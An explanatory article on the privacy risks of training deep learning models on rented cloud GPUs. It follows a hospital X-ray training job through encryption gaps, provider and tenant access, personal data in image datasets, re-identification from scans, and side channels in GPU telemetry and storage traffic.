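# Privacy risks of training deep learning models on cloud GPUs

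## How a training job runs on rented GPUs, and who can see it

In deep learning, a developer sets up a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts those numbers until the network gives good answers on a set of training examples. This arithmetic runs quickly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of operations at once. GPUs are expensive, and a project may need many of them for only a few days, so many organisations rent them from cloud providers, companies that let customers use machines in their data centres over the internet.

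Training on rented GPUs puts privacy at risk because the training data, the code and the finished model all pass through computers that somebody else controls. The provider usually serves many customers, called tenants, on the same infrastructure, and some of its employees can access the machines. In *Disguised-Nets*, a paper on training with images that outsiders cannot recognise, Sharma and Chen (2019) identify two things an adversary might want: the sensitive content of the training images and the trained model. Facts about the job, such as who is training, when, and on how many machines, are also useful to an observer and can leak even when the content does not. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a GPU's power draw, temperature, utilisation and memory use are enough to tell whether it is training a model.

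### One job, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It has 100,000 images, each with a diagnosis, but no GPUs, so it uses SageMaker, the managed training service of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

What the hospital wants to end up with is a set of weights, the adjustable numbers that together are the model. ResNet-50, a common image network, has about 25 million of them, roughly 100 megabytes. Training repeats one cycle many times. The GPU runs a batch of X-rays through the network, producing intermediate values called activations, and compares the output with the diagnoses. It then computes a gradient for each weight: how the error changes as that weight changes. Every weight takes a small step against its gradient,

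new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

and the next batch begins. In practice a rule called the optimiser refines this step, often by keeping running averages for each weight. From time to time the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimiser's averages too, so that a crash does not destroy days of work. With the popular optimiser Adam, which keeps two averages per weight, a full ResNet-50 checkpoint comes to about 300 megabytes.

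The job begins when the hospital's computer uploads the X-rays. It encrypts them with TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, so anyone tapping the line sees only scrambled bytes. This is encryption in transit. AWS's server decrypts the images as they arrive, then encrypts them again as it writes them to disk, which is encryption at rest. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* describes how its storage service, S3, has done this automatically for every new upload since January 2023, and how it decrypts a file when an authorised user requests it. By default AWS also manages the key, as AWS's *Protect Data at Rest Using Encryption* explains. Encryption at rest protects the images if someone steals a disk, but not if an intruder steals the hospital's login, because S3 will decrypt the files for anyone using that login.

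The hospital could instead encrypt the images with its own key before uploading them, and then S3 would hold nothing readable. But the training program needs the pixels, so the hospital has to send the key to the rented machine, where the images are decrypted into readable form (plaintext).

The data first reappears in the CPU's main memory. When the job starts, SageMaker makes the images and the hospital's training code available on the training machine, at locations listed in AWS's *SageMaker AI environment variables and the default paths for training storage locations*. The code opens each file, decodes it into a grid of brightness values, resizes it, perhaps flips it, and groups it with others into a batch. Each image is kept with its diagnosis and often its file name, which in a carelessly prepared dataset is the patient's number.

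The batch then crosses PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, into the GPU's own memory, which holds images, activations, gradients and weights in plaintext. This is unavoidable on an ordinary GPU because the chip multiplies pixel values by weights, and multiplying numbers encrypted with a standard cipher gives meaningless results. Schemes that compute on encrypted data exist, but they are much slower. Training also makes many passes over the dataset, commonly dozens, so each X-ray appears in plaintext repeatedly throughout the job.

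There is little dispute that ordinary machines lack encryption for data in use. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper from the largest GPU maker, says that until recently security covered data in motion and at rest, while data in use "remained at risk". *Confidential computing* (Attoresi), a briefing for the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes the same gap for cloud services that process data "in clear text". *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives more detail for inference, the running of a finished model. During inference, inputs and weights are plaintext in the host's memory and on the links between chips, where anyone with enough privilege on the machine can reach them. NVIDIA sells hardware that closes the gap, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the same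 business, so both have a reason to stress it. The EU regulator has no such commercial interest. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, also asks organisations to secure AI data during processing as well as at rest and in transit. Confidential computing does this in hardware by keeping data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator while the chip works on it.

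If the hospital spreads the job over several machines, each one trains on its own share of the X-rays, and the machines combine their gradients after every batch. AWS's *Protecting Data in Transit with Encryption* states that this traffic travels unencrypted inside the service unless the customer turns on encryption, which it advises healthcare customers to do. Encryption can lengthen training by an amount that depends on how much data the machines exchange. AWS seems to justify the default by what the traffic contains. Its *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* notes that machines usually send each other model information such as weights, "not the training dataset". But sending only model information does not necessarily protect the X-rays, because each gradient is computed from the particular images in a batch. *Privacy Inference Attacks and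 Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers attacks that reconstruct training records from the intermediate results of training.

The job also writes logs. A training script mostly prints the error and accuracy after each pass, but developers also print file names while debugging, and many scripts save sample images so that someone can check that the loading code works. If the hospital's program fails and writes a description of the failure to the expected file, SageMaker returns the first 1,024 characters in the job's status record, according to AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output*. If that description named the X-ray that caused the failure, the name would appear in a record that people may not think of as medical data.

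SageMaker copies checkpoints to S3 during training and the final model when training ends, leaving only the scratch folder on the machine. S3 therefore accumulates a series of snapshots of the weights. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, tells customers to checkpoint regularly because it may take a faulty machine out of service in the middle of a job. The hospital can download the finished model, or leave it with the provider and send new X-rays there for diagnosis. If it leaves the model there, the exposure continues for as long as the hospital uses it.

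### How much each form of rental shows

Customers who want the most control rent a bare machine instead of using a managed service like SageMaker. A bare machine is a whole physical server with no provider software dividing it among tenants. CoreWeave works this way and makes customers responsible for their own programs and data. The provider still supplies the building, network, servers, GPUs, operating system image and GPU drivers. Each server also has a network card that runs its own Linux system, separate from the customer's. CoreWeave uses these cards to start the machines over the network, enforce security rules, and export logs and metrics. By default, its clusters also include security software from another company, CrowdStrike. CoreWeave promises to look at the data in a customer's storage "only as needed for critical operations", but the customer has to rely on CoreWeave's judgment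 of what counts as critical.

Cloud providers run virtual machines with a hypervisor, software that divides a physical server into several simulated ones. On conventional hardware, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs and of the GPUs attached to them. Whether any person can do this depends on how the provider has built its system. AWS states that on its current design, called Nitro, no employee of any rank can log in to the host or read a customer's memory, and that maintenance staff have only a limited set of logged commands, none of which reaches customer data. This restriction inconveniences AWS, because its engineers cannot debug some rare faults in place and have to reproduce them with the customer on separate hardware. AWS also commissioned the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and quotes it as having "found no gaps" that would compromise AWS's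 claims "as a matter of design". This is better evidence than a policy, but a design review does not test every machine in operation, and AWS itself writes and updates the Nitro software. The design therefore protects data from AWS's staff more than from AWS as a company.

On a managed platform, the provider also learns about the job from what the customer enters. To start the job, the hospital fills in a request that says where the images are, which code to run, what kind of machine to use and where to put the result. A provider that rented out a bare machine would have to work out most of this from the outside.

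A fine-tuning service, in which the customer adapts a model the provider already owns, gives the provider the most control. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which the customer hands over a dataset and a few settings, the provider does all the training, and the customer never gets the weights. A hospital that fine-tuned a commercial model this way would hand over its data and could only query the resulting model.

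### Who may look

A provider's employees don't all share the company's interests, and a curious technician can look at things the company would never want anyone to see. Providers respond by restricting access. CoreWeave, for instance, says that only authorised personnel have access to its infrastructure, according to role and need. Much harm is also accidental. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) cites an Intel Security study that attributed 43 per cent of data leaks to employees, about half of them unintentional. The figure covers organisations in general, so it applies as much to the hospital's own staff as to the provider's.

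Subcontractors are harder to identify. The company the hospital pays may rent its buildings, buy security software from another firm, or own no machines at all. Vast.ai, for example, is a marketplace where other firms and individuals offer GPUs. In *Vast.ai*, a review of the service, Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain that customers generally learn only the underlying provider's location. Without the provider's name, a hospital cannot assess its staff.

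An intruder may break into the provider's systems or, more easily, steal the hospital's password. Other tenants normally see nothing because the provider isolates customers from one another, but isolation can fail. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding model weights in GPU memory, lists ways an outsider might reach them: another virtual machine on the same server, a GPU that shares the same high-speed links, or a device attached to the PCIe bus. *CloakLM* concentrates on models in service and treats training as safer, on the ground that the weights are then short-lived and sit on tightly controlled machines. That may be true of a laboratory with its own cluster, but the hospital trains on machines that someone else controls, and its checkpoints remain after the job ends.

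A government can legally order the provider to hand over the data it holds. Such an order is most useful for obtaining stored data, but it yields little if the provider has only ciphertext and no key. It can't recover plaintext that exists only briefly in memory unless the provider captures it while the job runs.

The table takes the hospital's job with default settings and without confidential computing.

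| Step | Provider and its staff | Subcontractor | Intruder | Other tenant | Government with an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Images, at the receiving server | Images, if it runs that server | Images, from inside that server | Nothing | Images, by live capture |
| Storage | Images, if the provider can use the key | Images, if it runs the storage and can use the key | Images, with the hospital's login | Images, if the hospital sets permissions wrongly | Images, if the provider can use the key |
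| CPU memory | Images and diagnoses, unless the design shuts staff out | The same, if it owns the machine | The same, with control of the machine | The same, if isolation fails | The same, by live capture |
| GPU memory | Images, activations, gradients and weights, unless the design shuts staff out | The same, if it owns the machine | The same, with control of the machine | The same, if isolation fails | The same, by live capture |
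| Traffic between machines | Gradients and weights | The same, if it runs the network | The same, from inside the network | The same, if isolation fails | The same, by live capture |
| Logs | Whatever the script prints, plus usage readings | The same, if it does the monitoring | The same, with the hospital's login | Hints from shared hardware | Whatever the provider has kept |
| Checkpoints and download | Weights, if the provider can use the key | Weights, if it runs the storage and can use the key | Weights, with the hospital's login | Weights, if the hospital sets permissions wrongly | Weights, if the provider can use the key |

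### Curious or malicious, inside or outside the model

Security researchers call a provider honest-but-curious if it runs the job correctly but tries to learn from what it sees, and malicious if it may also alter the data, the code or the model. Much work on private outsourced computation assumes an honest-but-curious provider. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a cloud company depends on its customers' trust and would lose it if tampering were discovered.

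The argument is reasonable for a large company but weaker elsewhere. It depends on customers detecting misconduct, and a customer who cannot see inside the machine may be unable to detect a changed line of code. It also doesn't cover an intruder or an employee with a grudge, who have no reputation with the hospital to lose. For that reason, *Trusting What You Cannot See* assumes a misbehaving or compromised provider that manipulates training while trying to escape notice. The argument also barely applies to a provider that only looks at the data. If the provider copied the X-rays and changed nothing, the hospital would still have a good model and no reason to complain. Sharma and Chen, who assume an honest-but-curious adversary, still conclude that the data owner must either trust the provider completely or protect the data and the model before handing them over.

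The other distinction is how much access an attacker has to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include a confidence score for each possible answer. Mireshghallah and colleagues use both terms to classify attacks that infer things about the training data from the model. They treat direct exposure, in which the attacker gets the data itself, as a separate category.

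In an ordinary rented job, the provider can have white-box access to the model and can also reach the gradients, every checkpoint and the X-rays themselves. A provider that has the X-rays doesn't need to infer anything from the weights. Inference matters when the hospital disguised the images before upload, when it deleted them afterwards but left the model in storage, or when someone obtains the model without the data. The fine-tuning service reverses the usual positions, because the provider has the weights and the hospital has only black-box access to the model trained on its patients' images.

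## Personal information in the training images

A provider with access to a customer's training images can learn a lot by simply looking through them. Sharma and Chen treat this as the simplest attack that any protection must withstand. Photographs may show faces, number plates, the inside of a home or a letter on a table. Medical images show the patient's body and often the disease.

The files also carry information outside the picture, including patient numbers that may serve as file names. Training programs commonly read images from one folder per category, so the hospital's X-rays might sit in folders named "pneumonia" and "normal". Anyone who can list the contents of those folders can learn each patient's diagnosis without knowing how to read an X-ray. Cameras add Exif data to each photograph, which can include the time, the coordinates and the camera owner's name. Hospital scanners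 add similar data, which can include the patient's name and the date of the scan.

Times and places can identify people without any picture. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out its own searches, were given simulated records of people's movements. The agents could search only public information, and they identified the right person in 72 per cent of the cases where the records pointed to one person unambiguously. A folder of dated photographs with coordinates, all taken by one person, is the same kind of record, usually with fewer points.

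### What turns up in real datasets

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of links to 12.8 billion captioned web images for training AI models. Users download the images themselves. In April 2025 the team took a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, 12.8 million entries, and found that about a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used text-recognition software to extract any writing in the images, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags personal information, on that writing and the captions. They checked flagged images by hand because Presidio raised many false alarms.

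The training images included pictures of credit cards with names and security codes, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

The team estimated that CommonPool contains about 168,000 résumés and cover letters of people who can be found online, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000. A keyword search of one-thousandth of the collection gave 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that did not look fake. For 168 of these, the team found a person online, usually on LinkedIn, who matched at least three details in the document. Of the 168, 112 showed a postal address. Some disclosed a disability, the result of a background check, or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The estimate is a minimum because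 the keyword search missed some résumés and the team excluded every applicant it could not find online.

About 102,000 of the downloaded images had a location field in their metadata. The download program had garbled those fields, so the team extracted them again for 5,000 images and found exact latitude and longitude in 28.6 per cent. About 6 per cent of the images with exact coordinates also included a full name. If those 5,000 are typical, about 29,000 images in the sample and 29 million in all of CommonPool include the exact coordinates of where they were taken.

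CommonPool comes from the open web, so a provider that stores a customer's copy gains little that it could not have downloaded itself. The audit is more useful for showing how hard it is to know what a large dataset contains. CommonPool's curators warned that a dataset of that size very likely contained sensitive data. They filtered out sexual content and supplied a face-blurring tool, but the passports remained in the dataset. One person found their own medical records in an earlier collection, LAION-5B, and a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. A company that trains on its customers' private uploads has the same difficulty knowing what its dataset contains, and outside auditors cannot check those unpublished images.

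### What a model can infer from an ordinary photograph

An image with no face or document in it can still reveal where it was taken. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can often infer the location from small clues. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites results from DoxBench, a test on photographs taken by ordinary users. OpenAI's o3 named the right metropolitan area for 99 per cent of them, reasoning from street layouts, architecture and infrastructure, and its median error was 5.46 kilometres. On photographs of people at private homes, o3 had a median error of 1.09 kilometres when using web search and a zoom tool.

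An error of one kilometre narrows the search only to a neighbourhood, but a surname in a file name might then be enough to identify the house. o3 is a 2025 model, and several stronger generations have followed it, so a provider's employee could probably locate images more accurately today than these figures suggest. *Not Where You Think* (October 2026) confirms that reasoning models can locate ordinary images from visual content alone, and its experiments used only the standard access that any customer can buy.

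Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online, then asked vision-language models and 60 human participants to infer personal attributes of the people who made them. The models beat the humans on every attribute. The person in the frame mattered most for physical traits and occupation, while income was linked to the surrounding objects, so covering faces may not hide income. The models' explanations were less reliable than their answers. They often cited common objects such as mobile phones, which made the inferences worse.

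These people chose what to show in the videos they published, so private footage could be more revealing or just duller. Users' views are also more mixed than the benchmark results. In *Through Their Eyes* (2025), 14 of 17 participants reported that a model could infer locations or activities, for example from billboards or a local snack. One said a model might recognise Nordic furniture and estimate the family's income from it. But participants generally thought income, education and occupation were hard to infer accurately without explicit cues. The study recorded impressions, not accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison with human raters is the stronger evidence.

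*Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, REVAL, in which vision-language models struggled to recognise specific details such as home addresses, telephone numbers and card numbers. This weakness offers limited protection, because ordinary text-recognition software can read printed numbers, and Hong and colleagues used it to find cards and licences. Vision-language models add the ability to reason from the rest of the scene. *MultiPriv* (2025), which tested more than 50 of these models on 36 privacy-related attributes, concludes that reasoning contributes more to the risk than perception does.

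Several pictures of the same person reveal more than any one of them. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites work in which models combined clues across images into increasingly detailed profiles. This is easy when a training set's files are grouped by person, as in face recognition and in medical studies that follow patients over time.

### The cost of looking at a million images

Size used to give large datasets some protection. Looking at each of a million images for ten seconds would take one person about 2,800 hours, or some sixteen months of full-time work, so few curious employees would try.

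A model removes most of that labour. Commercial services charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. Suppose an image takes 1,000 tokens and a short description of it takes 100. A million images then come to 1,000 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens, so the bill is

1,000 × (price per million input tokens) + 100 × (price per million output tokens).

At assumed prices of $1 and $5, the total is $1,000 + $500 = $1,500, or 0.15 cents an image. At ten times those prices it would be $15,000, well within the budget of a criminal or a competitor. The hospital's 100,000 X-rays would cost a tenth as much.

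A GPU provider could run a freely downloadable model on its own idle machines, so it wouldn't need to pay a model company, and no other company would have a log of the queries. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* points out that, for re-identification in general, running a model locally lowers the cost per target and removes the trail that a hosted service would keep.

Searching data for personal information to exploit is also easier than auditing it. Hong and colleagues confirmed their finds by hand, which limited their audit to millions of samples instead of billions. A snooper who wants a few usable passports can tolerate many false alarms and skip most of that checking. A lightweight detector can pick out the images that contain faces or writing, so the compute-heavy model needs to process only those.

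Linking data to names has become easier as well. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* cites work on text by Lermen and colleagues, in which language-model agents matched accounts on the Hacker News forum to LinkedIn profiles. The agents found up to 55 per cent of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches they proposed were correct. Older automated methods found almost none. People in text datasets can therefore be identified even after their names are removed, as they can in photographs.

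### Removing names, metadata and faces

The usual remedy is to remove identifying details before upload, and part of this is simple. Software can delete the Exif and scanner data, give the files random names and replace folder names with numbers. Sharma and Chen's scheme numbers the categories this way and keeps the key off the cloud. But a radiologist could probably work out which diagnosis each number stands for from a handful of X-rays in each group.

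Faces are harder to hide because software first has to find them. CommonPool's download program blurs faces at positions that a detector called SCRFD marked in advance. To estimate how many faces SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. Rekognition reported a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The team inspected all of these images and found real human faces in 854, while the rest were drawings or false alarms. So at least 0.854 per cent of the samples had a face that the program would leave unblurred. At that rate, about 109 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion samples would have one, and Hong and colleagues give a range of 100 to 119 million.

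Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. Many were still sharp, and 48 of the 854 images showed a child. The count excludes faces that both detectors missed.

Blurring also leaves captions unchanged. In another part of the audit, the team collected 142 samples that linked a full name to a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, and SCRFD had marked faces for blurring in 119. Blurring those faces would achieve little, because the captions give the names. In the datasheet for the collection, *DataComp* (2023), the curators thought it might still be possible to identify people after blurring.

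CommonPool's program downloads each picture and then blurs any faces in it. If a customer runs the program on a rented machine, the provider could copy the original before it is blurred. Blurring hides faces from the provider only if the customer does it before the images leave their premises.

Blurring faces before training has little effect on accuracy. CommonPool's curators trained models with and without blurring and found similar performance. But models trained on the blurred images could still classify race and gender much better than chance. The curators suspected that the models had used clues outside the face or had learned from faces the blurring had missed. Hong and colleagues' count of missed faces makes the second explanation plausible.

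Medical journals have long tried to hide patients' identities by placing a black bar across the eyes. *How much of a face is a face* tested whether generative AI could fill in what such bars hide. The researchers covered different parts of 10,000 synthetic faces, had a model reconstruct the missing parts, and used a free face-verification program to compare the results with the originals. When they covered only the eyes, the program still matched 98.9 per cent of the faces, which isn't surprising because most of each face was still visible. When they covered the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth together, it matched 33.9 per cent, which is more worrying because the mask had removed every major feature. The synthetic faces themselves came from a generative model, and the results may differ for real clinical photographs.

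Anyone choosing a face-hiding method should therefore test whether a machine can undo it. *HYDRO* (2026) describes a test that trains a network on pairs of disguised and original faces to recover the originals, then measures how close it gets on new faces. A provider could train such a network without the customer's originals if it knew which tool the customer had used and could run that tool on public photographs.

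Even if no one can restore a blurred face, the rest of the picture may identify the person. Sharma and Chen question whether blurring a target is enough for this reason, and they measure such exposure by training a network to recognise what protected images contain. Person-recognition systems already use clothing, gait and carried items as well as faces. Sharma and Chen also raise a problem with methods that add noise to hide an object of a preset size. The same face fills the frame in a portrait and takes up a few pixels in a street scene, so no single setting suits both. Blurring is also unsuitable when a model needs the part it removes, as a face-recognition model needs faces.

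### Head scans and the faces inside them

Hospitals routinely remove names from scans, but a head scan also records the surface of the skin. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, tested whether that surface identifies the patient. They recruited 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had recently had a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head, and took five photographs of each person. Software built a three-dimensional face from every scan and produced ten photograph-like views of it. The researchers gave these views to Microsoft's commercial face-recognition service, grouped as 84 possible people, and then submitted the real photographs. The service's first choice was the correct scan for 70 of the 84 volunteers (83 per cent), and the correct scan was among its top five choices for 80.

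Face recognition has improved since. *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection* (Schwarz, Prakaashana et al., 2025) reports a match rate of 98.1 per cent among 207 people. Microsoft has meanwhile restricted access to its service, but this helps only a little. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides et al., 2025) reports that free software still matched 58 to 59 per cent of 182 people.

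All these tests gave the software a short list that was certain to include the right answer. They also involved the easier kind of search. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* distinguishes between starting from a known person's photograph and looking for their scan in a dataset, as the 2019 experiment did, and starting from an unknown scan and looking for its owner among everybody alive. A technician at the provider who wonders whether a neighbour is among the patients has the easier task, while one who wants to put names to a whole folder of scans has the harder one.

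The standard defence is defacing, which alters the face in the scan but leaves the brain intact. Some programs, such as PyDeface, align the scan with a template and erase the face region, as *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) explains. Others, such as mri_reface, replace the face with an artificial one. In the 207-person test, mri_reface cut the match rate from 98.1 to 8.2 per cent, and a third program, MiDeFace, to 11.6 per cent. Random guessing would succeed about 0.5 per cent of the time, so some identifying detail remained after both.

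*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) estimates how often defaced scans, from which the face has been removed, could be matched to the right person as the list of candidates grows. The study simulated a population in which each person had 1,000 random features, added enough noise to reproduce a match rate that earlier work had reported for 157 people, and then enlarged the population. The rate fell from 9.6 per cent with 157 candidates to 0.8 per cent with 6,500 and 0.03 per cent with 865,000, roughly the number of adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area. When an attacker had replaced the missing face with an average one before matching, the rate fell from 37.6 per cent to 8.6 and 0.6 per cent for the same numbers of candidates.

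The 6,500 figure applies to an attacker who knows the person's city, sex, race and approximate age. A cloud provider may well know all of these, since it knows which city its hospital customer is in and the dataset may list the rest. A technician looking for one neighbour needs to search only the dataset, which could be smaller still. The simulation's more reassuring results therefore apply better to an outsider with a public scan than to a provider that holds the hospital's files.

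Generative AI might also rebuild an erased face. In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, on scans of 180 people and applied them to defaced scans of 484 others. The rebuilt faces were closer in surface shape to the real ones than an average face was, but this doesn't show how often face recognition would then succeed. In *Red Teaming mri_reface*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to do the same to 469 scans processed with mri_reface, using three attacks of increasing sophistication. Even the best attack produced faces no closer to the real ones than the average face. The artificial face that mri_reface adds seems to help because an attacker can't easily tell where it ends and the real scan begins. Schwarz, whose group at the Mayo Clinic developed mri_reface, co-wrote that paper, so an independent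 test would be useful. In a separate comparison of 11 methods, a committee of outside experts for ADNI, a large Alzheimer's study, recommended mri_reface, mainly because it left the brain untouched in every test scan, as *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* reports.

Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, polled specialists on 34 types of brain data. The experts judged only unaltered head scans from MRI or computed tomography (CT) to be identifiable. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the likelihood of naming the person at 4 for these scans and 2 once the face was removed. They advised removing the face rather than blurring it, because software might reverse the blur. They also rated the likelihood of telling individuals apart from defaced scans at 4, since each brain is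 distinctive. They thought these differences would seldom reveal a name without a public collection of named brains for comparison. However, a provider that trains models for several hospitals might hold two scans of the same patient, one with a name attached, and the named scan could identify the other.

The experts rated only people with no visible abnormality in skull or brain, and assumed that someone had already removed names and other identifying data. A hospital's training data for a diagnostic model differs because it includes many patients on account of an abnormality. *Development of a defacing algorithm*, which deals with CT scans of head and neck cancer patients, warns that teeth could in principle identify someone even after defacing, and recommends releasing defaced scans only to users who sign an agreement. The pneumonia dataset contains no faces, so defacing would not help.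 Its most likely privacy risks are the ages, dates and places stored with the X-rays, because many people have a unique combination of such details, as Pernet and colleagues note of brain datasets.

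## What usage records and shared hardware give away

Even if a hospital removes every name from its X-rays and encrypts every stored file, its cloud provider still knows how much data the training job reads, how heavily it uses the GPUs and how much electricity they draw. Providers need these readings to bill customers, replace failing chips and plan their power supply. The readings contain no patient data, but they describe the job in some detail. If the provider has not separated its customers properly, other tenants can sometimes get these readings and much other information.

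### Power, heat and the rhythm of training

NVIDIA GPUs have built-in counters that report the GPU's condition. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different workloads on nine GPU models and read nine of these counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the CPU. They trained a classifier on the readings, and it distinguished training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. It mistook about 3 per cent of the other jobs for training.

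Training stands out because it takes more arithmetic than running a finished model. A finished model only runs each batch through the network, while training also computes gradients, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as that pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update at the end of each training cycle is the most recognisable phase. They think memory speed limits the update, so the processor is briefly less busy and draws less power.

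Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded five seconds at a time while it ran 17 language models and 25 unrelated programs. From the current alone, without the GPU's counters, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They tested a single GPU, so other chips may give different results. A cloud provider has physical access to its machines, so it could fit such a probe even to a bare-metal server whose operating system the customer controls.

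Both pairs of researchers want regulators to be able to detect secret training runs, so they tested ways of disguising one. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried, such as mixing training steps with dummy queries, slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and an improved classifier still caught at least about 98 per cent of the disguised runs. A company that wanted to hide its training from its provider would face similar slowdowns.

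Providers also have a commercial reason to sort jobs in this way. A data centre can install more servers than its power supply could feed at full load, as long as they do not all peak together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which inference left about 21 per cent power slack but training left only about 3 per cent, because the GPUs in a training job peak in step. The readings are easy to collect. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) notes that most AI hardware already reports its utilisation to data-centre management software. The server in that study drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts while training a Llama language model, with its GPUs 93 per cent busy on average.

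*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the same idea to the electricity use of a whole data centre, where many smaller jobs blur the signal. The researchers had no real measurements and used simulated power data, so the results are weaker evidence than the single-GPU recordings.

Someone without access to a GPU's usage readings can estimate how busy it is by giving it extra work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) sent puzzles to a GPU and found that the response times changed when the GPU was also running other work. They describe the results as rough indicators, not proof. The method requires permission to run a program on the GPU, which another customer has whenever a provider lets two customers share one.

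### Estimating the size of the model and the dataset

Storage traffic tells a provider more than power does. Suppose it notices that a job writes a 140 GB checkpoint every hour. Developers commonly store each weight of a large model in 2 bytes, which gives

140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2 bytes per weight = 70,000,000,000 weights.

A model with 70 billion weights is almost certainly a large language model, so the provider has a good idea of what the customer is building. This estimate is too high if the file also contains the optimiser's averages. With Adam's two averages at 2 bytes each, the file holds 6 bytes per weight and the model has only about 23 billion weights. The provider can often tell which estimate is right when training ends, because customers tend to save the finished model without the averages. A final file one third the size of the checkpoints would suggest the model has about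 23 billion weights.

Reads from storage reveal the dataset in the same way. If a job reads 150 GB, then reads the same 150 GB again 20 minutes later, and keeps doing so, the dataset is 150 GB and each pass over it takes 20 minutes. Photographs prepared for training often take up about 110 KB each, so

150,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 110,000 bytes per image ≈ 1,400,000 images.

If each image is a separate file, the provider may not need to guess the size of an image, because the storage service handles a separate request for each one and can count them. The total might identify the dataset, since ImageNet, a well-known public image recognition dataset, has about 1.3 million training images of roughly this size. The provider can also count the passes through the dataset, and a job that runs for 30 hours at this pace makes 90. If the training machine first copies the dataset to its own disk, it reads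 the dataset from the storage service only once, so the provider learns the size of the dataset but has to estimate the number of passes from the GPU readings.

When several machines train together, the traffic between them gives a second estimate of the model's size. In one common method of combining gradients, each of N machines sends

2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × (size of the gradients)

after every batch. If the hospital trained its 100 MB ResNet-50 on eight machines, each would send about 175 MB per batch. The provider knows how many machines it has rented out, so it can run the sum backwards and arrive at 100 MB. The interval between bursts gives the time per batch. Encrypting this traffic hides the gradients, but it barely changes how much data the machines send or when they send it. Developers who compress their gradients, or who split one model across several machines, produce patterns that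 are harder to read.

GPU memory use is a rougher guide because it includes weights, gradients, averages and activations, and because training software often reserves more memory than it needs.

These calculations matter most when the customer rents bare machines, because a managed service learns much of the same information from the job request. Repeating them over time also reveals changes. A hospital that retrained every month on all its X-rays would show the provider how quickly its archive was growing, and a company whose checkpoints suddenly became ten times larger would give away a new project before announcing it.

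### Recovering the design of a network

The layers of a neural network run one after another, and each kind of layer loads the chip differently. An observer who tracks that load closely enough can work out the order, type and size of the layers. Together these make up the network's architecture, which companies often treat as a trade secret. Security researchers call this kind of leak, through timing, power, memory use or traffic, a side channel.

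Leaky DNN, published in 2020, was an early attack on training. The attacker runs a program on the same GPU as the victim's training job, and the GPU serves the two in turn. Every switch delays the attacker's program slightly, by an amount that depends on what the victim was doing. A second neural network used these delays to reconstruct the victim's layers and their settings. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), surveying such attacks in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, note that attacks based on these delays need no physical contact with the machine. The attacker and victim must share a GPU, so customers who rent whole GPUs are safe from this method, but those who rent a slice of one may not be.

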